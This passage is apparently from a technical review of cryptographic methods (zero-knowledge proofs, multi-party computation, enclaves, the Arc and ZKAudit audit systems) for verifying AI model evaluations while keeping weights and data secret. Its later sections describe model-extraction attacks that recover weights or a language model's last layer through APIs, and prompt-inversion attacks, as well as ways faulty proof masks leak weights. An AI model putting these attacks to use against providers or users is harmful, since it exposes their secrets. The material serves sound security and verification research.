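2. Both put money in escrow.
3. The customer sends the test set to the provider.
4. The provider runs the model on every example and returns the outputs with proofs.
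5. The customer computes the accuracy and pays if it reaches the agreed target.

The order protects this test, since the provider can't change its weights afterwards and the customer can't change the questions. But after step 3 the provider has the test set and can train its next model on it. The provider may also back out at that point, having already read the questions. The customer could withhold the answers, since it computes the accuracy itself, but a provider can usually work them out or buy them.

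The test set can therefore be used for only one model, and replacing it can be expensive. Kang and colleagues need 600 examples and about $100 of computing to show, with 95% confidence, that a small image classifier's accuracy is within five percentage points of the target. To get within one point, they need 14,979 examples and about $2,500 of computing. Their protocol assumes that obtaining a labelled example costs more than proving the model's result on it, so a new test set would cost more than the proofs did.

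Evaluators already face this problem when they test through a provider's ordinary paid interface, which shows the provider every question. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model took only the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and not the fully held-out part. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that contracts and promises not to keep logs still require the evaluator to trust the provider, and that even a careful provider can accidentally let questions into training data. They cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

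In principle, the provider could instead hand over its weights and let the evaluator run the test. Trask and colleagues know of no case where a leading company gave an outside evaluator its weights for this purpose.

### Computing on secrets that neither side shares

An ordinary zero-knowledge proof requires one party to hold both the weights and the input. Researchers have proposed three ways to run the model without such a party when neither side will share its secret with the other.

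The first is multi-party computation, in which several computers work together on numbers that none of them can read. Suppose a user wants to hide x1 = 4 and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The user picks 60 at random, sends it to one server as a share, and sends 45 to another. Each share on its own is random, but together they add up to 105, which leaves a remainder of 4. If the weight, 3, is public, each server multiplies its share by it, getting 79 and 34. These add up to 113, which leaves 12, the correct product. If the weight is also secret, the provider splits it the same way. The servers must then exchange messages to multiply the two split numbers, and a language model needs an enormous number of such multiplications. The secrets are safe as long as the servers don't pool their shares.

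Protecting against servers that cheat makes this take more communication and time. In 2022, Kang and colleagues put the requirements at up to 550 gigabytes of communication and 657 seconds per example, on toy datasets.

*PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, splits the model into three blocks to limit the amount of computation-heavy two-party work. The model owner and the data owner run only the first block as a two-party computation, and the data owner receives the resulting activations. The data owner then runs the second block, whose weights are public, and proves the result without revealing the block's input. The model owner runs the third block, whose weights are secret, on that result and proves the final output. A single prediction therefore combines a hidden-input proof with a hidden-weights proof. The drawback is that each side learns some activations, the data owner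 from the first block and the model owner from the second.

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider calculate with encrypted numbers. For example, the user encrypts 4 and 1, the provider multiplies the encrypted values by its weights, 3 and 2, adds the products and subtracts 5, and the user decrypts the result, 9. The provider never sees the input or the output, but the user can't tell whether it used different weights. To rule that out, the provider would have to prove that it did the encrypted arithmetic with the committed weights. *NanoZK* describes its proofs as compatible with homomorphic encryption but doesn't combine the two. Kang and colleagues considered homomorphic encryption impractical beyond toy datasets, even without a proof.

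The third way relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip also signs a list of hashes of the software it is running. Each side checks this list before sending its secret over an encrypted connection. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called this the most promising option for keeping both sides' data private, but noted that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. An early trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), didn't settle the question. It used GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets.

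Trask and colleagues have since used the method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on private questions from AILuminate, a safety test. The model ran inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and the evaluator received only overall scores. Both sides could also hide parts of their code from each other, as long as those parts called only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

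The evaluator still has to trust the chip makers, whose lowest-level software is closed, and assume that they won't collude with the cloud company. In this trial the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, so the evaluator's main protection against Google was the chip makers' independence.

### Arc: adding audits to a secret computation

*NanoZK* says that neither multi-party computation nor homomorphic encryption gives any assurance that the right model ran. This is too harsh on multi-party computation, because protocols built to withstand cheating guarantee participants a correct result for whatever inputs they supplied. But the provider could supply the wrong weights, and someone who took no part can't check the result afterwards.

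Suppose servers use multi-party computation to run a bank's secret model on a customer's loan application without reading either. The model rejects the application, and a year later the customer wants to know why. The servers could audit the model and the application, again without reading them, but the bank might supply a different model this time, or the customer a different application. Keeping the original computation running for every customer would take far too many computing resources. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a system called Arc.

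Arc uses commitments to connect the audit to the original prediction:

1. During training, the owners of the data commit to their datasets, and the servers commit to the resulting model. The parties sign these commitments.
2. When a client asks for a prediction, the servers check that the model matches its commitment. They then compute the answer, commit to the input and the answer, and sign again. The client keeps the commitments and signatures as a receipt.
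3. For an audit, the client presents the receipt along with the original input and answer, while the model owner and the data owners supply theirs again. The servers check everything against the receipt and compute the audit function without seeing any of it in the clear.

Only the client gets the audit result, such as which features of the application mattered most or whether a small change would have altered the decision. Clients can request only audits on an approved list, and only for predictions they received, so that nobody can use fake audits to extract information about the model. The servers can identify anyone who supplies data that doesn't match the receipt.

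The difficult part is checking a commitment against numbers that the servers hold only as shares. Recomputing a hash this way is very slow. Arc treats the numbers as coefficients of a polynomial, which for the toy model's parameters is

g(β) = 3β + 2β² − 5β³

The model owner commits to this polynomial in advance. At the audit, the parties draw a random β and the servers evaluate the polynomial on their shares. This takes little computation because they only multiply by known numbers and add. If β is 2, the result is 6 + 8 − 40 = −26. Revealing −26 would give away an equation about the weights, so the model owner first commits to a random mask, say 40, and the servers reveal −26 + 40 = 14. The model owner then proves that the committed polynomial and mask also give 14. If the owner had entered −4 instead of −5, the servers would have got 22 and the proof would fail. In practice, β comes from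 a huge range, so the check almost always catches a wrong number.

With this check, a receipt takes 720 bytes regardless of the model's size. An alternative that commits to every number separately needs 11 gigabytes for a language model with 85 million parameters. For a much smaller image classifier, Lycklama and colleagues found that checking with an ordinary hash took more than thirty hours per prediction over a slow network, while Arc's overhead ranged from a few seconds to a few minutes across all their models. Arc's checks still took at least ten times as long as the secret inference itself. Commercial language models are also far larger than 85 million parameters.

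Arc also has a version with less overhead for services that don't need multi-party computation. The client sends its input unencrypted to a server that runs the model normally, and a proof of inference replaces the servers' joint signature. The client can still request an audit later, but the server's operator can read the input.

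## How a proof hides the weights, and how it can leak them

In Arc, the model owner adds a mask before anyone sees a polynomial's value at a random point, because the unmasked value would give an equation that the weights must satisfy. Proofs of inference contain many such values, and some systems reveal them without masks.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) proved part of a run of Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. The proof is 4.34 MiB, which is too small to contain the model, and the auditor checks it without having the weights. But a small proof can still leak some information about the weights, and small leaks add up over many proofs.

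### What unmasked proofs give away

Add a 0 to the toy model's three secret numbers, since provers commonly pad lists to a power of two. The provider turns the list 3, 2, −5, 0 into a polynomial in two variables:

F(u, v) = 3(1 − u)(1 − v) + 2(1 − u)v − 5u(1 − v) + 0·uv

When u and v are each 0 or 1, all terms but one vanish, so F(0, 0) = 3, F(0, 1) = 2, F(1, 0) = −5 and F(1, 1) = 0. Sumcheck, the procedure that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one value, can show that these four numbers add up to 0:

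1. The provider adds F(u, 0) and F(u, 1) and sends the result, 5 − 10u. The auditor sets u to 0 and then to 1, gets 5 and −5, and checks that they add up to 0.
2. The auditor picks a random u, say 2, for which the first message gives −15. The provider sends F(2, v) = −13 + 11v. The auditor sets v to 0 and then to 1, gets −13 and −2, and checks that they add up to −15.
3. The auditor picks a random v, say 3, for which the second message gives 20. The provider opens its commitment at (2, 3), which means that it reveals F(2, 3) and proves that the committed polynomial has this value there. The auditor checks that the value is 20.

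A real proof applies sumcheck to matrix products and other sums with far more terms, but the messages have the same form.

The first message reveals that w1 + w2 = 5 and b + d = −5, where d is the padding. An auditor who knows that the padding is 0 therefore learns from this message alone that the model's constant, b, is −5. The opened value adds another equation, 2·w1 − 3·w2 − 4·b + 6·d = 20.

Even if the auditor saw only the opened values, four proofs would be enough:

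| Random point | Opened value | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 9 | w1 − 2·w2 − 2·b + 4·d = 9 |
| (2, 3) | 20 | 2·w1 − 3·w2 − 4·b + 6·d = 20 |
| (3, 2) | 13 | 2·w1 − 4·w2 − 3·b + 6·d = 13 |
| (3, 3) | 30 | 4·w1 − 6·w2 − 6·b + 9·d = 30 |

The only solution is 3, 2, −5 and 0.

A single opened value lets people test whether a secret model is a copy of a public one, by computing the public model's value at the same point and comparing the two. The opened value works like an unsalted hash, even if the provider salted the commitment.

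If each proof revealed one equation, recovering a billion weights would take a billion proofs, but real proofs can reveal far more. Many recent systems commit to weights by arranging them in rows, extending each row with redundant numbers and hashing the columns. The auditor then checks some randomly chosen columns, each of which contains one number from every row. Song arranges the 596 million weights of the language model Qwen3-0.6B in 574 rows of about a million weights, makes each row four times as long, and checks 123 columns per proof. If the auditor could read those columns, about 10,000 proofs would supply enough equations to solve for every row, and a service that proved a million answers a day would produce that many in about 15 minutes. Solberg's estimate for Sable is about 20,000 proofs.

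### Masks

A hiding commitment is necessary but doesn't solve this problem. Chen and colleagues blind each commitment in ZKTorch by adding a random multiple of a fixed group element, much like the last term of a Pedersen commitment. This hides the polynomial until the provider opens the commitment. The blinding doesn't change the opened value, so F(2, 3) would still be 20.

One remedy is to put random numbers in the padding. The toy model never uses the fourth entry, so the provider can replace the 0 with a random r before committing. If r = 40, the value at (2, 3) becomes 20 + 6 × 40 = 260, which is 58 in arithmetic modulo 101. The auditor learns nothing about the weights from this value, because every set of weights gives 58 for some r. For example, w1 = 0, w2 = 0 and b = 9 give 58 when r = 83.

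This protection lasts for only one opening, because r is now part of the commitment and stays the same in every proof. At (3, 2) the value is 13 + 6 × 40 = 253, which leaves 51. The auditor subtracts 51 from 58, which cancels r and gives w2 − b = 7.

The provider therefore needs at least as many random numbers as there are openings. In some of ZKTorch's blocks, Chen and colleagues replace a secret polynomial g with

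f(x) = g(x) + (xⁿ − 1)·b(x)

where b is a random polynomial. The data sits at n points where xⁿ = 1, so the added term is 0 at those points and leaves the data unchanged. Everywhere else it makes the value random. A proof evaluates such a polynomial at most three times, so they choose b with enough random coefficients to cover three values.

Weights are harder to protect this way, because the provider commits to them once and may prove millions of answers. Song points out that any fixed amount of padding in a hashed commitment eventually runs out. Adding a fresh mask to each proof doesn't help, because the auditor has to read the exact stored numbers to compare them with the hash. Song instead checks the columns inside the proof. The auditor knows which column positions were checked, but the contents stay in the witness, and the proof shows that they match the published commitment. The weights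 therefore stay protected however many proofs the provider makes.

The messages that the provider sends during sumcheck need a mask as well. Song uses a method from an earlier proof system called Libra, which works like this on the original F:

1. The provider commits to a random polynomial, say M(u, v) = 7 + 4u + 9v, and states that its four values add up to 54.
2. The auditor picks a random multiplier, say 5.
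3. They run sumcheck on F + 5M, whose values should add up to 0 + 5 × 54 = 270, or 68 modulo 101.

The first message is now 120 + 30u, or 19 + 30u modulo 101, instead of 5 − 10u. The auditor can still check it, since 19 and 49 add up to 68, but can't tell which part comes from the weights. The auditor picks the multiplier only after the provider has committed to M. Otherwise, a provider with a false sum could misstate the mask's sum to cancel the error. This mask covers only the messages, so the value of F at the end needs separate protection.

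### Using a mask twice

If a provider uses the same mask in two proofs, anyone who has both can subtract one from the other, just as the auditor did with 58 and 51. Song therefore requires the provider to use fresh masks for every proof attempt, including retries, and to erase them once it releases the proof. The provider must also never restore masks from a snapshot (a saved copy of a running machine), because a server restored from one after a crash could use an old mask for a new answer.

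One of Song's provers saves memory by recomputing its masks from a short random key whenever it needs them. Keeping the weights secret then also depends on AES-256, the cipher that expands the key, and on the provider erasing the key afterwards.

A faulty mask is hard to notice because the proof still passes every check. The auditor's program tests whether the statement is true, not whether the numbers in the proof are properly random, and Song notes that leaking any of the provider's secrets doesn't affect soundness. Song proved the same small statement more than once and found that the proofs had no 64-byte block of private data in common. A test like this would catch a provider that copied a mask, but could easily miss masks that were related.

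### What the simulator must reproduce

For the toy sumcheck, a simulator that doesn't have the weights has to produce the commitments, both messages, the opened value and the evidence that this value matches the commitment. If the messages weren't masked, the simulator would have to work out 5 − 10u from the public statement alone, and anyone who knew the weights could spot a wrong message. Masks let it pick the challenges 2 and 3 first, choose the final value at random, and work backwards to random-looking messages that pass the checks.

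The simulator has to get all these values right jointly. In the padding example, 58 and 51 each look perfectly random, but their difference reveals w2 − b. Song's simulator therefore chooses all the values the auditor will see together, so that they pass every check. It then builds the hash trees around those values, puts random data in the places where the auditor doesn't look, and sets the outputs of the hash function to match its challenges.

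Song's theorem covers many customers who pool their proofs and choose new requests after studying old ones. For up to 2⁴⁸ proofs, it bounds the statistical part of their advantage in telling real transcripts from simulated ones at about 2⁻⁸⁸. The full bound adds terms for the ciphers, the one-time setup proof, and any failures that depend on secret data. The theorem also treats the hash functions as ideal random functions, a common assumption that no real hash function strictly meets. Song used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the core of the masking argument for a single proof. Other parts of the theorem, including the steps that set the hash outputs, have only a written proof.

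### Which systems are zero-knowledge

Researchers call this field "zkML", short for zero-knowledge machine learning, but not every system in it is zero-knowledge. Lim and Yong use the term for the research area and call their own output "sampled arithmetic proofs". Their system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, proves a sample of the model's steps and opens the weight polynomials at random points without adding masks. They say that it "may reveal information about witness or weight polynomials" and make no zero-knowledge claim. They tested it only on models whose weights were already public.

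| System | Is it zero-knowledge? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | not claimed | no masks |
| Sable | no | its proofs contain unmasked values |
| ZKTorch | claimed | blinded commitments and a short description of a simulator |
| ZK-DeepSeek | claimed | relies on an existing proof system |
| FlashProve | claimed | by Song's account, a computer-checked proof for single requests, but not yet for batches |
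| FlashProve-Next, first version | claimed | a written theorem, partly checked by computer |
| FlashProve-Next, faster version | not yet shown | the simulator is incomplete |

Chen and colleagues argue that each of ZKTorch's blocks is zero-knowledge and that a standard result extends this to any combination of them. For the step that merges many block proofs into one, they describe a simulator that picks random group elements as commitments and computes the rest to fit. Real commitments look just as random because the provider blinds them. The argument is brief and depends on the software blinding every commitment to secret data, since anyone could test guesses about the data against an unblinded commitment.

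Wang leaves the hiding in ZK-DeepSeek to Kimchi, a general-purpose proof system. This is sensible, but Kimchi hides only what the designer puts in the witness. To connect its components, ZK-DeepSeek multiplies the entries of a matrix by powers of a random number, adds them up, and checks that one component's output has the same sum as the next one's input. Each sum gives a linear equation like F(2, 3) = 20, except that the unknowns are usually activations. The sums therefore have to stay hidden inside the merged proof. If a provider handed over the component proofs separately with the sums as public values, the auditor would collect equations about the model even if Kimchi worked perfectly.

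Song's theorem covers the first version of FlashProve-Next, which took about an hour on a graphics processor to prove a short answer from Qwen3-0.6B and produced a 150 MB proof. The faster version takes about seven and a half minutes and produces an 8 MiB proof, but it runs on a different processor and with fewer checks. Song has so far checked the faster version's masking only at small sizes and lists a complete simulator as an open problem. The masks include an extra pair of random values to randomize the ratio between two published numbers. A designer could easily overlook such a ratio, and a complete simulator would have to account for all of them.

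Song's 30-billion-parameter test used public weights and kept only the activations secret, so it doesn't show that the method can hide weights at that scale. The test also didn't connect the proved calculation to the answer that the service returned.

### What can leak outside the proof

Even if a proof's contents reveal nothing, its size, arrival time, or absence may leak information. To address this, Song lists everything an outsider is allowed to learn. The simulator receives only what is on the list, so any other observable difference that depends on a secret counts as a leak.

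Most of the list consists of things that commercial interfaces already return:

- the request, the visible answer and the reason it ended
- token counts, including tokens of hidden reasoning
- how many tokens came from a cache
- the service tier and an identifier for the software behind it
- error messages, and the timing of the text as it appears

Customers therefore learn the length of the hidden reasoning but not its content. The rest is public information about the proof system, such as model updates and announced outages. The list excludes running counts of requests, which machine handled a request, and which requests the provider processed together.

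#### Size and timing

If longer hidden prompts produced larger proofs, customers could estimate a prompt's length from the proof's file size. The faster version of FlashProve-Next prevents this by padding every proof to 8 MiB.

Proving time could reveal similar information, so the provider releases each proof at a fixed deadline even if it is ready earlier. A customer who asks for a proof that never existed gets the same reply as one who asks for an abandoned or expired proof.

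The visible answer can also take longer to arrive, because the provider has to record activations while the model runs. In Song's measurements with a 4-billion-parameter model, recording reduced throughput by about 1% for a single short request and 13% for eight long ones. The theorem doesn't cover this delay, so Song has to assume that the delay depends only on public information.

#### Batching and retries

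Proving several requests together saves a lot of time, but it can reveal customers' prompts and answers to each other. Lim and Yong put up to twelve requests into one proof and cut the proving time per request from 99 seconds to about 15. They confirmed that a request's answer didn't change when they changed the other requests in its batch. However, their checking program takes the prompts and answers of every request in the batch as input, so a customer who wanted to check a shared proof would have to see everyone else's.

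Song gives every response its own proof and random identifiers. If the identifiers were consecutive, a customer who received number 5,000 at noon and 9,000 an hour later would know how many requests the service had handled in between.

An honest prover occasionally has to restart because of an unlucky random challenge. It releases only a successful attempt, so the random values in the proof are not perfectly uniform. Song bounds the chance that an attempt fails this way at 2⁻¹³⁸. Over 2⁴⁸ proofs with four attempts each, this adds up to 2⁻⁸⁸, the largest statistical term in the theorem.

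#### Whether a proof exists at all

FlashProve-Next lets the provider serve answers with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The proof compares steps of the run with a reference calculation and allows for some rounding error. If an honest run had an unusually large rounding error in one of those steps, the provider couldn't prove the answer. Whether this happens depends on the activations, which depend on the weights and hidden instructions. From the missing proof, the customer would learn that a rounding error somewhere in the hidden computation had exceeded the limit.

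Even a tiny failure rate is too much for strict zero knowledge. Suppose it is 2⁻²⁰ per response, or about one in a million. Someone who sends 2²⁰ requests sees at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

A simulator without the weights can't determine which requests should fail. If it always produces a proof, an observer can distinguish it from the real service about 63% of the time. An attacker could do better than sending random requests by writing prompts designed to cause large rounding errors and watching which ones fail.

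Failures that don't depend on secrets, such as random crashes, don't cause this problem, because a simulator can imitate them by flipping its own coins. Song's target for an honest service also happens to be a failure rate of at most 2⁻²⁰ per response, but none of those failures may come from rounding errors.

Song shows that no fixed tolerance can accept every honest answer, because some inputs will always push the error in an honest computation above it. FlashProve-Next instead calculates a separate tolerance for each step from the step's actual inputs and published limits on how much each operation may round. As long as the provider's chips and software stay within those limits, the provider can prove every honest answer, even for a malicious prompt.

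In tests on about 4.2 million individual steps from six models, no honest step fell outside its tolerance. But even if one step in two million failed, the tests would have had about a 12% chance of finding no failures. Because a single proof checks hundreds of steps, that would put the failure rate per response far above 2⁻²⁰. The guarantee therefore depends on the rounding limits, and Song found a common configuration that breaks them. By default, the machine-learning library PyTorch lets the graphics processor store some partial sums at low precision. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 rows tested from two kinds of matrices in Qwen3-0.6B were outside the tolerance, some by a factor of 31. Switching to settings that respect the limits reduced throughput by 1% to 3%.

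A provider can't hide a rounding failure by announcing an outage, because an outage that starts when a proof fails reveals the same thing as the missing proof. It can announce outages only for reasons unrelated to the hidden contents of a request, such as a disk failure or a bug found in offline tests. If a rounding failure happens on a live request, Song would have the provider disclose it and repair or withdraw that configuration, which limits the leak to requests made before the change.

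## What the proved outputs reveal

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the result, and enough results can reveal the weights. Suppose an auditor may send any input to the toy model and gets the exact output with a perfect proof each time. The outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are −5, −2 and −3. The first is the constant b, and subtracting it from the other two gives w1 = 3 and w2 = 2. The auditor now has the whole model, although none of the proofs leaked anything.

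A provider can limit this by releasing less detail than the exact outputs, such as only a label or a score computed over thousands of answers.

### The counting bound

A result that can take m different values reveals at most log₂(m) bits about the secrets used to compute it. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves this for programs that compute an output from a secret, and a program reaches the limit only if all m outputs are equally likely.

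| Result | Possible values | Most it can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| one of ten labels | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| accuracy score over 10,000 items | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |
| one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| right-or-wrong list for 10,000 items | 2^10,000 | 10,000 bits |
| 100,000 logits of 16 bits each | 2^1,600,000 | 1.6 million bits |

Bits from separate results add up, because two results with m values each have m² combinations.

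The bound also limits how much a result helps an attacker guess the secret. In 2009, Smith proposed measuring how exposed a secret is by the chance that an attacker guesses it in one try. After seeing a result, the attacker guesses the most likely secret that would have produced it. No secret was more likely beforehand than the attacker's original best guess, and there are only m possible results, so the chance of a correct guess grows at most m-fold. If all 9,261 triples of whole numbers between −10 and 10 are equally likely for the toy model, a yes-or-no answer raises the chance from 1 in 9,261 to at most 2 in 9,261. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a theorem that extends this limit to anything else the attacker might guess, such as a single weight.

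However, the bound ignores what the bits are about. One bit can be a person's HIV status.

Average figures can also mislead. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a guess at a random 64-bit password. Its answer discloses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because it is almost always no. But if the attacker already has a candidate that is right with probability one half, the answer for that candidate discloses a full bit. Similarly, a provider's answer about whether its weights match one particular public model reveals almost nothing, unless somebody already suspects a copy.

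A competitor may not need the weights, because it can train another model to imitate the original's outputs. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes doing this to commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn a text into a list of numbers. The outputs cost about $88 and $68, and the estimated cost of the whole imitation is under $300.

An imitation can be very close even if its weights are different. Reordering a network's neurons changes none of its answers. In many networks, neither does doubling the weights that go into a neuron, along with its constant, and halving the weights that come out. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, rebuilt two small classifiers and got the same label as the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs. They stress that such agreement doesn't identify the weights. (Their procedure could read some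 of the original's internal values, so it isn't an attack that an outsider could run.)

### Recovering weights from answers

Researchers have recovered weights through commercial prediction services since at least 2016. A common type of model, logistic regression, computes a number y like the toy model's and converts it into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

A logistic regression model converts a weighted sum of its inputs, y, into a probability, p. An attacker who sees p can recover the sum, since y = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each probability gives one linear equation in the weights, so a model with d weights and a constant takes d + 1 queries to solve. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested the method on models they had trained in their own Amazon accounts. They copied one with 650 queries and another with 1,485, each in under three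 minutes. When they used only labels, their attacks on various kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which are easy to recognize from a network's outputs. A ReLU unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the toy model were such a unit, its output for (x1, 0) would stay at 0 until x1 = 5/3 and then rise with a slope of 3. For (0, x2), the bend would be at x2 = 5/2 and the slope after it would be 2. In a larger network, the attacker queries points along a line to find bends, then measures how the slope changes there in different directions, which gives the ratios between one unit's weights. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can compute what enters the second and repeat the procedure. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares this to breaking a cipher. Cryptographers took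 decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs, but designers of neural networks don't consider such attacks.

An attacker who sees only labels can trace the boundary between them. If the toy model approves a loan whenever its output is positive, the boundary is the line 3·x1 + 2·x2 = 5. Two points on it, such as (5/3, 0) and (0, 5/2), give the ratio of the weights and bias, 3 : 2 : −5. Labels can't reveal more than this ratio, since 6, 4 and −10 would produce the same labels.

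The first method for recovering ReLU networks from labels, published in 2024, took exponential time. A 2025 method reduced this to polynomial time, though its demonstration still relied on access to the network's internals. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) then recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone. The attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries to recover roughly 2,600 parameters. With ten classes, that many labels could carry seven billion bits, but the parameters contain only about 100,000 bits at the precision achieved. The counting bound can therefore far exceed what an attack extracts.

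Training a network to resist these attacks has not worked so far. The TraintoDefend defence gives neurons similar weights, which makes their bends hard to tell apart, and the attacks that existed at the time did not succeed within a 48-hour limit. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the measurements still contained the weights, but the old attacks sorted them wrongly. A new sorting rule raised recovery of the protected layer from 0% to 100% on six small networks.

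#### Language models

These attacks don't carry over to commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an attacker can send only tokens and so can't change an input by a tiny amount. The models are also orders of magnitude larger and contain parts, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle.

Carlini and colleagues started from the last layer instead, which turns a few thousand numbers into logits for tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose this layer received only one number and had weights of 1, 2 and 3 for three tokens. Every list of logits would then be a multiple of (1, 2, 3), such as (2, 4, 6) or (5, 10, 15). An attacker who noticed this would know that the model's width, which is the size of the layer's input, is one, and would also know the layer's weights up to a scale factor. To find a real model's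 width, the attacker collects slightly more lists than the width and counts how many are linearly independent.

OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but it let users raise chosen tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five and subtracted the increase, until they had log-probabilities for every token. Recovering the whole last layer, up to a similar ambiguity, cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. They recovered only the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths, and it and Google then changed their interfaces.

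Most providers now return a log-probability only for the token the model picks, and no longer let users adjust logits. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, got around these limits by sampling the same prompts repeatedly until enough tokens had appeared under every prompt. On 32 open models, their estimates of model width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million. In most proof systems, the auditor knows the width anyway.

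Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, offers a reason, based on a small artificial network. An attacker could vary one of its 2,048-parameter matrices in 1,792 independent ways without changing any output, because the network's inputs never exercised those directions. More queries don't help recover parameters that have no effect on the outputs. For language models, published attacks on outputs have recovered one layer and some dimensions, while a proof with faulty masking could expose every layer.

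### What a proof changes

All these attacks work on ordinary answers, which customers receive with or without a proof.

Proofs help the attacker in some ways. Without them, a provider might update its model halfway through an attack, and the attacker would unknowingly mix equations about two sets of weights. If the proofs all use the same commitment, the attacker knows that the weights haven't changed. A proof of exact whole-number arithmetic also rules out random rounding differences in the answer. A provider that suspects an attack can't quietly send that customer slightly wrong answers, because it couldn't prove them.

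The public number format might also help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that large models often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. Infinitely many matrices fit the logits they collected, but only one should consist entirely of such low-precision numbers. Finding it is hard in general, though perhaps not in every case. If the provider published an unsalted hash of the matrix, the attacker could use it to confirm the answer.

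An auditor who gets a few hundred proved answers is unlikely to be the main danger, though. The attacks above needed between hundreds and billions of answers, and anyone with an account can request answers without proofs.

### What outputs reveal about inputs and training data

If the weights are public and the input is hidden, an auditor who sees the toy model output 9 can work out that 3·x1 + 2·x2 = 14. If x1 and x2 are non-negative whole numbers, the only possible inputs are (0, 7), (2, 4) and (4, 1). An auditor who also knows that x2 is at most 3 knows the input is (4, 1).

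A language model's answer often repeats part of the question, so an auditor who sees a summary of a medical record learns much of what the record contains. Probabilities reveal more than text does. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a full list of next-token probabilities contains everything in the model's final internal state, up to a linear transformation, and uses such lists to reconstruct hidden prompts. *StyleRec* (2025) describes earlier work that recovered prompts without probabilities. Hiding the prompts but showing the answers therefore gives users little privacy when a third party audits their traffic. The provider could also commit to the answers and release only a result computed from them.

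Outputs can also reveal training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes an attacker who gives a model the beginning of a training text and succeeds if the model continues it word for word. Some simpler models store training examples in their parameters, so Tramèr and colleagues could learn about individual records by recovering the model. A proof would strengthen such evidence by ruling out that the provider made up the answer.

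Totals that look harmless on their own can expose one person when compared. Suppose a provider proves that 412 of its 5,000 training records are from diabetics, then removes one patient's record and proves that the number is now 411. Anyone who knows whose record the provider removed can tell that this patient has diabetes.

### ZKAudit: releasing only the result of a function

In ZKAudit, the system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the auditor proposes a function F of the training data and the weights, and receives only F's result and a proof. The auditor sees individual answers only if F's result includes them.

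The proof is about the real training data because the provider first proves how it trained the model:

1. The provider commits to each training record and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. Public random bits fix the order in which training uses the records. Otherwise, the provider could plant hidden behaviour in the model by choosing the order.
3. The provider trains the model from random or public starting weights and proves each batch of updates.
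4. The provider publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

An update changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Suppose the toy model outputs 9 for (4, 1), but a record gives 10 as the right output. A small update might change the weights from 3, 2 and −5 to 3.04, 2.01 and −4.99, which raises the output to 9.18. If the proof stored numbers with a scale of only 10, rounding would erase all three changes. Training therefore needs a finer scale than inference, and this makes proving slower. For one image and a small classifier, proving an update took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 4,096 and 328.3 seconds at 32,768. At the finer scale, the trained classifiers' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that from ordinary training.

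In the audit phase, the provider runs F on the committed data and weights, then publishes the result with a proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried the following audits:

| Audit | What F computes | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship, within 5 percentage points | an item's rank among 600 sampled items | film recommender | $0.42 |
| Censorship, within 1 percentage point | an item's rank among 14,979 sampled items | film recommender | $10.59 |
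| Copyright | whether training images resemble a rightsholder's image | classifier trained on 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Counterfactual | how recommendations change after training with altered inputs or settings | film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

The censorship audit is for someone who suspects that a platform is ranking a post or product lower than its own model would. The model scores a random sample of items, and F works out where the suspicious item falls among them. The sample sizes are the same as in Kang and colleagues' accuracy test. They follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples is likely to stray. For a margin ε and a 5% risk of missing by more than ε in a given direction, the number of samples is

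n = ln(1/0.05) / (2ε²)

The actual errors were smaller than the margins, at 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points.

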